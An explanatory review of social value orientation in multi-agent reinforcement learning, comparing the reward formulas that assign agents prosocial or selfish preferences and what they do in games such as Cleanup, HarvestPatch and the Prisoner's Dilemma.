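# Social value orientation in reinforcement learning agents, and whether it can be seen inside their networks

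## Social value orientation in people and its move into multi-agent learning

Social value orientation (SVO) is a concept from social psychology that describes how much weight a person gives to other people's gains and losses relative to their own. It is usually expressed as an angle. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. With an agent, unlike a person, whoever trains it chooses its orientation and can afterwards examine the network that learned under it.

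Suppose a person can split 100 dollars evenly with a stranger, or keep 85 and give the stranger 15. If she picks the even split, she gives up 35 dollars so that the stranger gets 35 more. Social value orientation (SVO) is her general readiness to make such trades. In *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) treat it as a continuous quantity, the amount someone will sacrifice to make another person better off, or perhaps worse off. A single choice measures it poorly, because both options total 100 dollars and someone who wants the largest joint total has no reason to prefer either. Also, someone who takes the 85 may care only about her own money, or may like being 70 dollars ahead.

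### The ring

Telling such people apart requires choices that trade one's own payoff against the other person's at different rates. In 1973 Griesinger and Livingston proposed representing all these choices on a circle, called the SVO ring. The horizontal axis shows one's own payoff, the vertical axis shows the other person's, and each point on the circle is a possible division. A person's SVO is the direction from the centre to the point they like best, measured as an angle anticlockwise from the positive horizontal axis.

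Murphy and colleagues centre their version of the ring on 50 for each side. The individualistic ideal (0°) is 100 for oneself and 50 for the other. The prosocial ideal (45°) is 85 for each, so this person gives up 15 compared with the individualist and the other gains 35. The altruistic ideal (90°) is 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. The competitive ideal (−45°) is 85 for oneself and 15 for the other, so this person also gives up 15 compared with the individualist, but to leave the other 35 worse off. The opening example offered the same uneven split, and a merely selfish person would take it there because the only alternative paid 50. On the ring 100 is available, so only someone who values the gap would choose this split. *Social Propensities* (2017) labels the same four directions by what each maximises: MaxOwn, MaxJoint, MaxOther and MaxRel (relative advantage).

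"Prosocial" covers two motives, wanting equal payoffs and wanting the largest total payoff. The ring cannot separate them because the point on the circle with the largest total also gives both sides the same amount. Murphy and colleagues separated them by adding choices in which the more equal option did not have the larger total. Of 79 consistently prosocial participants, 54 percent leaned towards equality and 45 percent towards the larger total. Murphy and colleagues also classified 56 people at a European university with three different questionnaires and found, on average, about 59 percent prosocial, 35 percent individualistic and a few percent competitive. Pure altruists are rare in such tasks.

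### Given payoffs and effective payoffs

Interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978, underlies these labels. It starts from the given matrix, a table of the outcome each player gets from each combination of choices. According to the theory, people transform this matrix in line with their broader preferences and act on the result, the effective matrix. *Self-Interest and Beyond* (Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of two partners who prefer different films but want to go to the cinema together. Each also considers what the other would like, and they choose based on the reweighted table. The transformation can happen without deliberation, as when parents respond to a child's needs out of habit.

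The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect in four cells. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that both players prefer the outcome of two altruistic moves to that of two selfish ones. The given payoffs below come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). An altruistic row player replaces her own payoff in every cell with the column player's.

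| Row player, column player | Given payoffs (row, column) | Effective payoff for an altruistic row player |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 |
| cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 4 |
| defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 0 |
| defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 |

On the given payoffs, the row player should defect, because she gets 4 rather than 3 if the column player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if he defects. On the effective payoffs, she should cooperate, because she gets 3 rather than 0 if he cooperates and 4 rather than 1 if he defects. The rules of the game and the money paid for each outcome are the same in both cases.

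Other orientations produce different tables from the same game. A player who adds the two payoffs gets 6 or 4 from cooperating and 4 or 2 from defecting, so she cooperates, as the altruist does. A competitive player, who subtracts the column player's payoff from her own, gets 0 or −4 from cooperating and 4 or 0 from defecting, so she defects, as the individualist does. Because two orientations lead to each move, an observer who sees only the move cannot tell which orientation the player has.

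A player's choice also depends on what she expects the other player to do. If she wants equal payoffs, she does best in this game by matching the other's move. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 people play the game once, anonymously, the correlation between SVO angle and cooperation was only 0.24. The transformation can also change with the partner. Van Lange and colleagues describe an experiment by Batson and Ahmad in which participants learned that the other player had just gone through a break-up, and then that she had defected. Among those whom the experimenters had asked to imagine her feelings, 45 percent still cooperated, while almost no one in the comparison groups did.

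### Agents that learn in a shared game

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In Go, the players' interests conflict completely, while in the card game Hanabi the players win or lose together. A one-shot matrix game leaves out much of what makes cooperation difficult, because cooperating is a single move that anyone can make. Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperativeness is a property of whole courses of behaviour, which agents must learn to carry out, and they studied it in Markov games. At each time step, a Markov game is in some state, and the players each see all or part of it and act at the same time. The state and the actions together determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state.

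A player's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into probabilities of actions. In the actor-critic agents of McKee and colleagues, one neural network produces both the policy and a prediction, called the critic, of how much training reward is still to come. Training makes an action more likely when it turned out better than the critic had predicted. The network is also recurrent, meaning that it passes an internal state from one time step to the next, so what the agent saw earlier can affect what it does now. This helps because the agent sees only a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself.

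The reward an agent gets from the game is extrinsic. An experimenter can add an intrinsic reward, a bonus or penalty that comes from the agent's own motivation, and train the agent on the sum. SVO can be added this way, as a penalty on divisions of reward that deviate from a target angle. McKee and colleagues draw a parallel with interdependence theory: the extrinsic reward corresponds to the given payoffs, and the sum the agent learns from corresponds to the effective payoffs.

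### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of this research uses two games described in detail in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). In both, five agents move about a grid and earn a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. Each can also fire a fining beam, which subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river in another part of the map. At every step, new waste has an even chance of appearing in the river, until waste covers 40 percent of it. Apples appear more slowly as waste builds up, and stop appearing when it reaches that limit. Every episode starts with waste at the limit, so no agent can eat until one leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the resulting apples go to whichever agents are in the field.

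In Harvest, the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of the empty spot. With three or more neighbours, the probability is 5 percent per step, so regrowth takes about 20 steps on average. With two neighbours it is 2 percent, and with one it is half a percent, an average wait of 200 steps in an episode of 1,000. With none, nothing grows back until the game resets. McKee and colleagues use a variant, HarvestPatch, in which the apples stand in separate patches and stop growing back in a patch once its last apple is taken. An agent that finds a patch's last apple can take it now for a reward of 1, or leave it and risk that another agent takes it.

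An agent thus helps by cleaning in Cleanup and by leaving apples unpicked in Harvest. Cleaning is easy to count, but an agent that leaves an apple alone may be sparing it or may just have been somewhere else. The temptations to defect also differ. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed cooperating and defecting agents in their own versions of both games. In Clean Up, apples grew only with at least three cooperators, and once enough others were cleaning, an agent earned more by not joining them. On the open Harvest map, a single defector ruined the others' returns, typically by eating the last apple in a patch.

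### Why researchers gave agents social preferences

The simplest way to train agents for these games is to let each learn independently from its own reward, treating the others as part of its environment. Agents trained this way mostly fail. Hughes and colleagues' agents did not reach a good outcome in either game. McKee and colleagues' selfish populations learned to stop fining one another but not to keep the river clean, and finished Cleanup with a collective return of about −10. Guo and colleagues' agents got a return of 0 in Clean Up when they learned only from their own apples, and 1,780 when another agent's apple counted half as much as their own. In open Harvest, the returns were 67 with individual reward and 420 with fully shared reward. Selfish learners also did worst in the two-player Cleanup of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*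 (2026). In one game in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), they get no reward because pulling the lever rewards only someone else.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) reports an exception in CleanUp-Lite, a reduced two-agent game, where learners without shared rewards matched a method built to maximise total reward. The failure of selfish learners therefore depends on the size and difficulty of the game as well as on their selfishness, though they have struggled in the full versions of Cleanup and Harvest for eight years.

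An inability to learn restraint does not explain it either. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied the game from which Harvest descends, and a single agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably. Groups at first wandered at random and did well. They then learned to pick apples so quickly that they stripped the map, and they collected less than half as many as they had by wandering. The harvest later recovered because the agents learned to hit one another with a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps. This left fewer agents picking at any one time, so the apples could grow back. Without the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies.

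An obvious remedy is to pay every agent the group's total. Hughes and colleagues objected that this breeds lazy agents, which collect reward for work that others do, and that it assumes away the question of how individuals with their own interests come to cooperate. Guo and colleagues' results on the first point are mixed. Fully shared reward brought only 970 in Clean Up, well below the 1,780 of partial sharing, but it was the best arrangement in open Harvest. Hughes and colleagues instead gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes, which behavioural economists had found in people. Agents with a penalty for earning more than the others solved Cleanup, with two of the five doing most of the cleaning. A penalty for earning less than the others did nothing for Cleanup but kept the apples growing in Harvest, where even one such agent fined those that picked too much. Two years later, McKee and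 colleagues used SVO, which has a single parameter, an angle they varied from 0° to 90°.

### What behaviour leaves open

A Harvest map full of apples can result from agents that limit their picking, from one resentful agent with a fining beam, or from agents that keep knocking each other out of the game. Similarly, agents that clean a river may differ internally. One agent's network may estimate how its co-players are faring and use that estimate to choose actions. Another agent, trained with the same orientation in its reward, may have learned only to use the cleaning beam when the water is dirty.

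Conversely, the altruist and the competitor in the Prisoner's Dilemma above make opposite moves, yet both need the column player's payoffs to work out their own effective payoffs. The individualist makes the same move as the competitor without needing the column player's payoffs. If trained networks work similarly, two agents that behave differently may carry much the same information about their co-players' outcomes but use it differently. Determining whether prosocial training changes how a network represents those outcomes, or only what the agent does, requires examining the network's activations, because counts of apples or cleaned river squares measure only behaviour.

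## Assigning an orientation through the training reward

To compare the networks of prosocial and selfish agents, researchers first need a training reward that makes an agent one or the other. They have used several formulas, most of which include an SVO angle, the agent's assigned orientation. The same angle can represent different preferences in different formulas, so an orientation of 45° is hard to interpret without knowing the formula.

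### The target-angle rule

McKee and colleagues built their rule on the reward angle, which describes how a group in fact divided its reward. Let r be an agent's own reward and r̄ the average reward of its co-players, the other agents in the game. The reward angle is

θ(R) = arctan(r̄ / r)

An agent that earns 1 while its co-players average 1 has a reward angle of 45°. If it earns 2 while they average 1, the angle is 26.6°, and if they earn nothing the angle is 0°. The training reward is

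U = r − w · |θ_SVO − θ(R)|

The agent's training reward is its full reward from the game minus a penalty for the gap between its observed angle and its assigned one. The weight w scales the penalty. McKee and colleagues tried a range of weights on populations of 20 agents at 90° and chose the one that gave the highest collective return in each game, which was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. They then used the same weights for every other angle.

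The formula gives no unit for the angle, but it is probably the radian. In HarvestPatch, an agent 45° off target would lose 0.16 per step if the angle is in radians, but 9 per step, the reward for nine apples, if it is in degrees. Even the smaller penalty adds up, because it applies at each of 1,000 steps, while an apple gives its reward only once.

This rule works poorly when agents earn rewards at different times. Suppose two agents take turns eating apples. At each step one has earned 1 and the other 0, so the reward angle jumps between 0° and 90°. An agent with a 45° target would be penalized for a 45° gap at every step, even though both agents end up with the same number of apples. For similar reasons, *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) argues that a model of social preferences should not depend much on whether players' rewards arrive at the same moment.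 McKee and colleagues therefore compute the angle from smoothed rewards, which Hughes and colleagues had already used to model inequity aversion. Each agent's smoothed reward is a running sum that shrinks by a fixed factor at every step and grows by whatever the agent has just earned.

### The weighted-sum rule

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced the penalty with a weighted sum:

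U = r · cos θ + r̄ · sin θ

They connect this formula to Griesinger and Livingston's model of human preferences. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues then used the formula to train agents with different orientations in several games (*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2023).

Geometrically, the training reward is the projection of the arrow from the origin to (r, r̄) onto a line through the origin at angle θ. It equals the arrow's length times the cosine of the angle between the arrow and the line, so it depends on how much reward there was as well as on how the group divided it.

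Because the formula is a weighted sum, the training reward over a whole episode equals the same weighted sum of the agents' total rewards, regardless of when each agent earned them. This removes the timing problem, so Madhushani and colleagues used no smoothing.

Both rules use the co-players' rewards in the training signal but don't add them to the agent's observations. McKee, Bai and Fiske describe a component that takes in everyone's rewards, computes U and passes it to the critic. The policy still chooses actions from the agent's own observations. Assigning an orientation therefore does not give the network any information about how its co-players are doing. If the network contains such information, it has learned to extract it from the agent's observations.

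### Two 45° agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The two rules favor different actions even in a single round of a simple game. Madhushani and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows what a 45° agent receives under each rule, with w set to 3 and angles in radians.

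| Agent's move, co-player's move | Payoffs (agent, co-player) | Target-angle rule | Weighted-sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3.00 | 4.24 |
| defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.64 | 3.54 |
| cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | −2.36 | 3.54 |
| defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The weighted-sum agent does better by cooperating whatever the co-player does, while the target-angle agent does better by matching the co-player's move if its penalty weight w is large enough. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both lie at the 45° target and incur no penalty, while the two unequal outcomes are 45° (0.785 radians) off target. For the target-angle agent to cooperate with a cooperator, the penalty has to outweigh the 2 extra points from defecting, so w must exceed 2 / 0.785, or about 2.55. Against a defector, it does better by defecting at any weight, since cooperating would lower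 its own payoff and make the payoffs less equal.

The weighted-sum thresholds follow from the tangent of θ, which is the most of its own reward the agent will give up to raise the co-player's reward by 1. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's reward by 2 and raises the co-player's by 3, so the agent does it when tan θ is above 2/3, or θ is above 33.7°. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's reward by only 1 and raises the co-player's by 4, so the agent does it when tan θ is above 1/4, or θ is above 14.0°. Between these two angles, it defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, where a lone defector got 4, the ratio of loss to gain is 1/3 in both cases, so the agent switches from always defecting to always cooperating at 18.4°.

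With two players, at least, a 45° angle thus means a preference for equal rewards under the target-angle rule and for a large total under the weighted-sum rule. These are the two prosocial motives that the SVO ring could not distinguish. If the possible outcomes form a circle around the origin, both rules favour the point at the assigned angle, provided w is large enough. With other sets of outcomes, the rules can favour different choices. Suppose a 45° agent can choose between 4 for each player and 10 for itself with nothing for the other. The weighted-sum rule gives it 5.66 for the even division and 7.07 for the uneven one, while the target-angle rule gives it more for the even division if w exceeds about 7.6.

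The two rules also differ at 0° and 90°. At 0°, the weighted sum is the agent's own reward, but under the target-angle rule the agent incurs a penalty whenever its co-players earn something. With w at 2, its training reward is 3 when it earns 3 and its co-player earns nothing, but only 2.43 when both earn 4. The 0° populations that McKee and colleagues call selfish trained with this penalty, so by the formula they had a slight incentive to keep their co-players' rewards low. At 90°, a weighted-sum agent gets nothing from its own apples, while a target-angle agent still gets their full value.

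McKee, Bai and Fiske use the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis to present the change of rule as a matter of implementation. At the computational level, which covers what a system does and why, SVO widens an agent's self-interest to include the interests of a group. At the algorithmic level, the reward angle represents how the group divides its reward. They treat the penalty and the projection as two implementations that leave the upper two levels unchanged. The Prisoner's Dilemma counts against this reading, because two agents at 45°, one under each rule, choose different moves there. They do so because they have different goals, which is a difference at the computational level. The weighted-sum formula also does not need a reward angle. It uses θ as a rate of exchange between an agent's own reward and the reward of others, and the agent may do best at a division far from θ.

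### The same angle in different games

The same weighted-sum orientation can also produce different behaviour in different games, because their payoffs differ. Madhushani and colleagues used versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, two cooperators get 3 each, a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 2, and two defectors get 0 each. In Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 4 each, a lone cooperator gets 0, and a defector gets 2 whatever the other player does. These payoffs imply the following thresholds for orientations up to 90°.

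| Game | Cooperates with a cooperator above | Cooperates with a defector above |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 33.7° | 14.0° |
| Chicken | 63.4° | −21.8° |
| Stag Hunt | −26.6° | no angle below 90° |

Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° for these games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all four angles lie outside the band from 14.0° to 33.7°, so each agent should have one move that is best whatever the other player does, and the agents did learn only unconditional strategies. In Chicken, 75° is above both thresholds, but a 60° agent still gains by defecting against a cooperator.

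In Stag Hunt, all four agents do best by matching their co-player, so their orientation matters only when they are unsure what the co-player will do. Cooperating has the higher expected reward if the probability that the co-player cooperates exceeds 1 / (2 + 2 tan θ). This threshold is 68 percent at −15°, 50 percent at 0°, 18 percent at 60° and 11 percent at 75°. An experimenter could not distinguish the 60° agent from the −15° agent by pairing each with a reliable cooperator, because both would cooperate.

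These thresholds apply to a single encounter. In the agents' games, a pair could meet repeatedly in an episode, and each agent set its odds of cooperating by collecting green or red resources. Choosing odds instead of a definite move does not change the thresholds, but repeated meetings could change them if a co-player responds to the agent's earlier behavior.

### Scale, zeros and losses

McKee and colleagues note that the reward angle does not change when everyone's reward grows by the same factor. Oddly, this means an altruistic agent (one with a target angle of 90°) whose own reward is 0 gets a training reward of 0 whether its co-players average 1 or 100. The weighted-sum rule would give it 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

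When no agent has earned any reward, the reward angle is undefined because calculating it requires dividing zero by zero. Without smoothing, this would happen at most steps, and with smoothing it still happens at the start of each episode. The published formula doesn't specify a value for this case, so a programmer has to choose one. Common software routines return 0° for the point (0, 0), which would give an agent with a target angle of 90° the full penalty before any agent had acted.

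As a side effect of smoothing, an agent that was off target when the apples ran out keeps receiving the same penalty until someone earns a reward again. While no one is earning, all the agents' running sums shrink by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

A plain arctangent depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so it gives 45° whether everyone loses 1 or everyone gains 1. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) restates the definition as tan θ = r̄ / r, which leaves the same ambiguity because angles 180° apart have the same tangent.

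The fining beam in HarvestPatch shows how the plain arctangent can make a harmful action look altruistic. An agent that fires loses 1 and its target loses 50, an average loss of 12.5 across four co-players. The plain reward angle for this event alone is arctan(12.5), or 85.4°, close to perfect altruism. An arctangent that accounts for both signs gives −94.6°. McKee and colleagues write the plain form, and smoothing hides the problem as long as the running sums stay positive. The weighted-sum rule avoids the problem because it gives a 90° agent −12.5 for firing. Under that rule, firing by itself gives a positive reward only for orientations below about −4.6°.

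The reward angle also depends on the choice of zero. It is measured from zero for each side, whereas the ring used by Murphy and colleagues is centered on 50 for each side, so their competitive ideal (85 for oneself, 15 for the other) has a reward angle of 10° instead of −45°. Adding a constant to every payoff in a matrix game changes the reward angles but not which move a weighted-sum agent prefers.

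In a longer game, even the weighted sum can be sensitive to such a shift. McKee, Bai and Fiske used Coins, in which two players collect coins of two colours in a room. A player gets 1 for any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. For a 45° weighted-sum agent, a coin in its own colour is worth 0.71 and one in the other colour −0.71, so it should leave the second kind alone. In two of their three studies with human participants, the researchers added 2 to each player's reward for every coin taken. Taking the other player's coin is then worth 2.12 to the agent. The agent still gains more if the other player takes that coin (3.54), but it now does better by taking the coin itself than if nobody takes it.

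### More than two players

Both rules average the co-players' rewards, which changes what 45° means in a group. With five players, the weighted-sum rule gives each co-player's reward a weight of one quarter of sin θ. At 45°, an apple the agent eats is worth 0.71 to it, and an apple a co-player eats is worth 0.18. In Cleanup, the agent should therefore leave the field to clean the river only if this brings the others, in total, more than four apples for each one it gives up.

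An agent counts every player equally when tan θ equals the number of co-players. With four co-players, the angle is about 76°. Madhushani and colleagues trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60°, 75° and 90° in a five-player game about eating mushrooms. Of these angles, 75° comes closest to rewarding the agent for the group's total. At 60°, each co-player counts 0.43 times as much as the agent itself, but in a two-player game the co-player would count 1.73 times as much.

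Under the target-angle rule, 45° still means earning as much as the average co-player, however large the group. But the average doesn't reflect inequality among the co-players. If an agent with a 45° target earns 1 while one co-player earns 4 and three earn nothing, its reward angle is 45° and it receives no penalty.

### Adding a social term to the agent's own reward

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* uses a third formula with an angle. Its agents estimate their co-players' rewards, but the formula is the same when they know them:

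U = r + α · (x · cos φ + x̄ · sin φ)

Here x is a running sum of the agent's rewards, and x̄ is the average of the co-players' running sums. The paper describes φ = 45° as weighting both equally, which is true inside the brackets, but the agent also receives r outside them.

The effect is easiest to see if x is just the current reward. Own reward then has the weight 1 + α cos φ and the co-players' average has α sin φ, so the formula amounts to a weighted sum (apart from overall size) at an effective angle θ with

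tan θ = α sin φ / (1 + α cos φ)

For α = 1, this angle is exactly half of φ. An agent with φ = 45° behaves like a weighted-sum agent at 22.5°, and one with φ = 90° like a weighted-sum agent at 45°. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, 22.5° falls between the two thresholds. An agent labeled "45°" may therefore always cooperate, match its co-player, or do the opposite of its co-player.

A larger α moves the effective angle towards φ, but never past it. With φ = 45°, the agent cooperates with a cooperator only if α exceeds 2.83. Running sums have a similar effect, because each reward counts again at every later step, in shrinking amounts. If future reward is discounted by a factor γ per step and the running sum shrinks by a factor γλ, this repetition multiplies α by 1 / (1 − γ²λ) in a long episode. For illustration, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 give a multiplier of 14.5, which raises the effective angle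 for φ = 45° and α = 1 from 22.5° to 42.3°.

At φ = 0°, the formula multiplies the agent's own reward by a constant or, with running sums, counts it repeatedly. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* uses this as a control to check whether an improvement comes from concern for others or only from larger rewards. The paper also tests a version that applies the weights to the number that sets how strongly the learning algorithm reinforces an action, instead of to the reward. The critic then still predicts the agent's own reward. In this version, the co-players' weight can approach, but not exceed, tan φ times the agent's own weight.

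### Inequity aversion and altruism with fairness

Inequity aversion has no angle. In the version that Hughes and colleagues gave to learning agents, an agent compares its running sum with that of each co-player separately. It loses a times the difference for each one that is ahead of it and b times the difference for each one that is behind, averaged over the co-players. For two players and a single round, this gives

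U = r − a · max(r̄ − r, 0) − b · max(r − r̄, 0)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an inequity-averse agent with b above 0.4 cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector, as the 45° target-angle agent does. But the target-angle agent treats rewards of 2 and 1 as being as unequal as 200 and 100, while the inequity-averse agent treats the second gap as 100 times as large. The inequity-averse agent also compares itself with each co-player separately, which reveals inequality that an average hides. The agent that earned 1 while its co-players earned 4, 0, 0 and 0 matches their average, but it would lose reward for being behind one of them and ahead of three. Zeros and losses cause no difficulty because the formula compares rewards by subtraction.

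*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines concern for others with concern for equality in a single formula, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution function. For two players,

U = (s · R^ρ + (1 − s) · R̄^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where s is the weight on oneself and ρ sets how much equality matters. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, uneven outcomes lose value, until at very negative values only the smaller of the two amounts counts. The paper describes ρ = 0 as the setting that ignores inequality, but by its own formula that setting is ρ = 1. Close to 0, the formula becomes a weighted geometric mean, which is zero whenever one player has nothing.

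The researchers searched over settings and used s = 0.3 in both of their games, with ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. With ρ = 1, s = 0.3 would correspond to a weighted-sum angle of 66.8°. The table applies these two settings and two others to the same Prisoner's Dilemma, with the agent's own payoff first in each pair.

| Training reward | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | Best move against a cooperator | Best move against a defector |
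|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward plus social term, φ = 45°, α = 1 | 7.24 | 8.54 | 3.54 | 2.41 | defect | cooperate |
| Inequity aversion, a = b = 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.50 | −2.50 | 1.00 | cooperate | defect |
| Altruism with fairness, s = 0.3, ρ = 0.2 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 | cooperate | defect |
| Altruism with fairness, s = 0.3, ρ = 0.6 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 2.76 | 1.00 | cooperate | cooperate |

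The last two rows have the same degree of altruism, but the agent cooperates with a defector only with the Harvest setting. With the Cleanup setting it does not, because an outcome of 0 and 5 is too unequal to be worthwhile.

The formula does not work for negative amounts, so the researchers apply it to gains and losses separately and subtract the second result from the first. This reverses the preference for equality when players lose. With s and ρ both at 0.5, a loss of 1 each counts as −1, while a loss of 2 for one player and none for the other counts as −0.5, so an agent that prefers equal gains would rather have one player bear the whole loss than split it.

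The formula also counts rewards from a different period. R and R̄ are discounted sums of the rewards each player receives in the rest of the episode, whereas the other methods use running sums of rewards already earned. In Cleanup, an agent that has just cleaned the river has a low running sum even if it is about to eat many apples, but a sum of future rewards includes those apples.

### When both players have an orientation

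The tables above hold the co-player's move fixed. If both players have an orientation, each one's best action depends on the other's. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) analyses this case under the weighted-sum rule. In its games, each of two players chooses one or more numbers, such as its speed at each moment, and has a cost that is a quadratic function of both players' choices. Each player minimises its own cost times cos θ plus the other's cost times sin θ. Without training any agents, Calderone and Oishi solve for the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone.

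If both players are at 0°, they reach the ordinary equilibrium between selfish players. If both are at 45°, they minimise the sum of their costs and reach the outcome that is best for the pair. If both are at 90°, each minimises only the other's cost, which generally leads to a third outcome. If one is at 0° and the other at 90°, both minimise the first player's cost and reach that player's ideal outcome.

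In some games, but not all, the equilibrium moves gradually between these points as the angles change. Calderone and Oishi express its shift away from the selfish equilibrium through terms of the form t / (λ + t), where t grows with the tangents of the two angles and each λ depends on the costs and on the ratio of those tangents. If every λ is positive, each term lies between 0 and 1, and the equilibrium stays inside the overlap of two ellipsoids around the selfish and the altruistic equilibrium. If some λ is negative, the denominator of its term reaches zero at one value of t, and the players' choices grow without limit as t approaches that value.

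When each player chooses one number, each player's best response to the other is a straight line, and the equilibrium is where the two lines cross. Changing a player's orientation tilts that player's line. At certain angles the lines are parallel, and near those angles they cross very far away.

This can happen when both players care about each other. In Calderone and Oishi's main example, one agent travels from left to right and the other from bottom to top, so their paths cross. Each agent's objective penalizes effort, straying from its planned path and being close to the other agent. When both have the same orientation, the equilibrium diverges at t = 1.1 and t = 2.2, or about 37.9° and 57.3° for each agent. The joint optimum at 45° lies between them, so a designer who raised both orientations step by step from 0° would meet the first divergence before reaching it. At 22.5° the paths still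 look much like those of selfish agents.

Above 67.5°, the problem has no solution. In this example, the cost of closeness keeps falling as the agents move apart, so an agent that gives enough weight to the other's cost and little enough to its own path does best by moving away forever.

Agents in Cleanup and Harvest cannot move towards infinity, because they choose among eight or nine actions and eat a limited number of apples. Calderone and Oishi also leave open whether players who adjust their behaviour step by step would reach these equilibria. Their result does show that a small increase in concern for others can change joint behaviour a lot. They prove a bound for the pair at 45° only where each player's cost is bowl-shaped in both players' choices taken together, which is not the case in the crossing-paths example.

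## What assigned orientations do to behaviour in a population

In 2020, McKee and colleagues trained 92 populations of 30 agents in each of two games, Cleanup and HarvestPatch. Each episode used five agents drawn at random from one population, so an agent kept meeting different co-players. In 12 populations per game, all 30 agents had the same orientation, with four populations each at 0°, 45° and 90°. In the other 80, orientations varied around a mean of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75°. Standard deviations ran from 5.6° to 11.3°, so nearly all the agents in a mixed population were within 25° of its mean.

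The table gives the average collective return at the end of training, together with an equality score. The score is 1 when all agents earn the same positive amount and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Orientations in the population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
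| All 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

In Cleanup, populations with a mean orientation of 45° or less earned almost nothing, whether or not their orientations varied. Uniform altruists earned 563.8, and mixed populations around 75° earned more than three times as much. In HarvestPatch, uniform altruists earned more than mixed populations. The earnings of mixed Cleanup populations around 60° had a standard deviation of 335.0, larger than their mean, which suggests that some of these populations learned to keep the river clean and others did not.

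The target-angle rule helps explain why 45° was too low for Cleanup. A 45° agent that leaves the field to clean while the others eat loses apples and also moves away from its target angle.

A population can have a high total return even if a few agents earn nearly all of it, so McKee and colleagues also compared median returns. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones (t(13.7) = 4.21, p < 0.001). In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones (t(35.9) = 2.43, p = 0.020). Given the sizes of these medians, the collective returns in the table are probably sums over all 30 agents. If so, agents earned an average of about 65 per episode in the best Cleanup populations and about 19 in uniformly altruistic ones.

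### Mixture or mean angle

McKee and colleagues concluded that agents learn better and more general policies in populations with diverse orientations. However, their design does not separate the effect of diversity from that of the mean angle, because they trained no uniform population at 75°. The tests of median return pool all the angles, so they compare uniform populations at 0°, 45° and 90° with diverse populations whose means lie between 15° and 75°. A third of the uniform populations were selfish, and in another third a few agents took most of the reward.

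They trained both mixed and unmixed populations only at 45°, where mixing made little difference. In HarvestPatch the mixed populations earned 764.1 and the unmixed ones 665.9, a gap smaller than the mixed populations' standard deviation of 236.3. In Cleanup both earned almost nothing. A regression within the mixed populations gives more direct evidence. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of orientations went with a slightly higher median return when the mean orientation was high (p = 0.030). In Cleanup, where the mixed populations had their most striking success, this interaction between spread and mean was not significant (p = 0.30).

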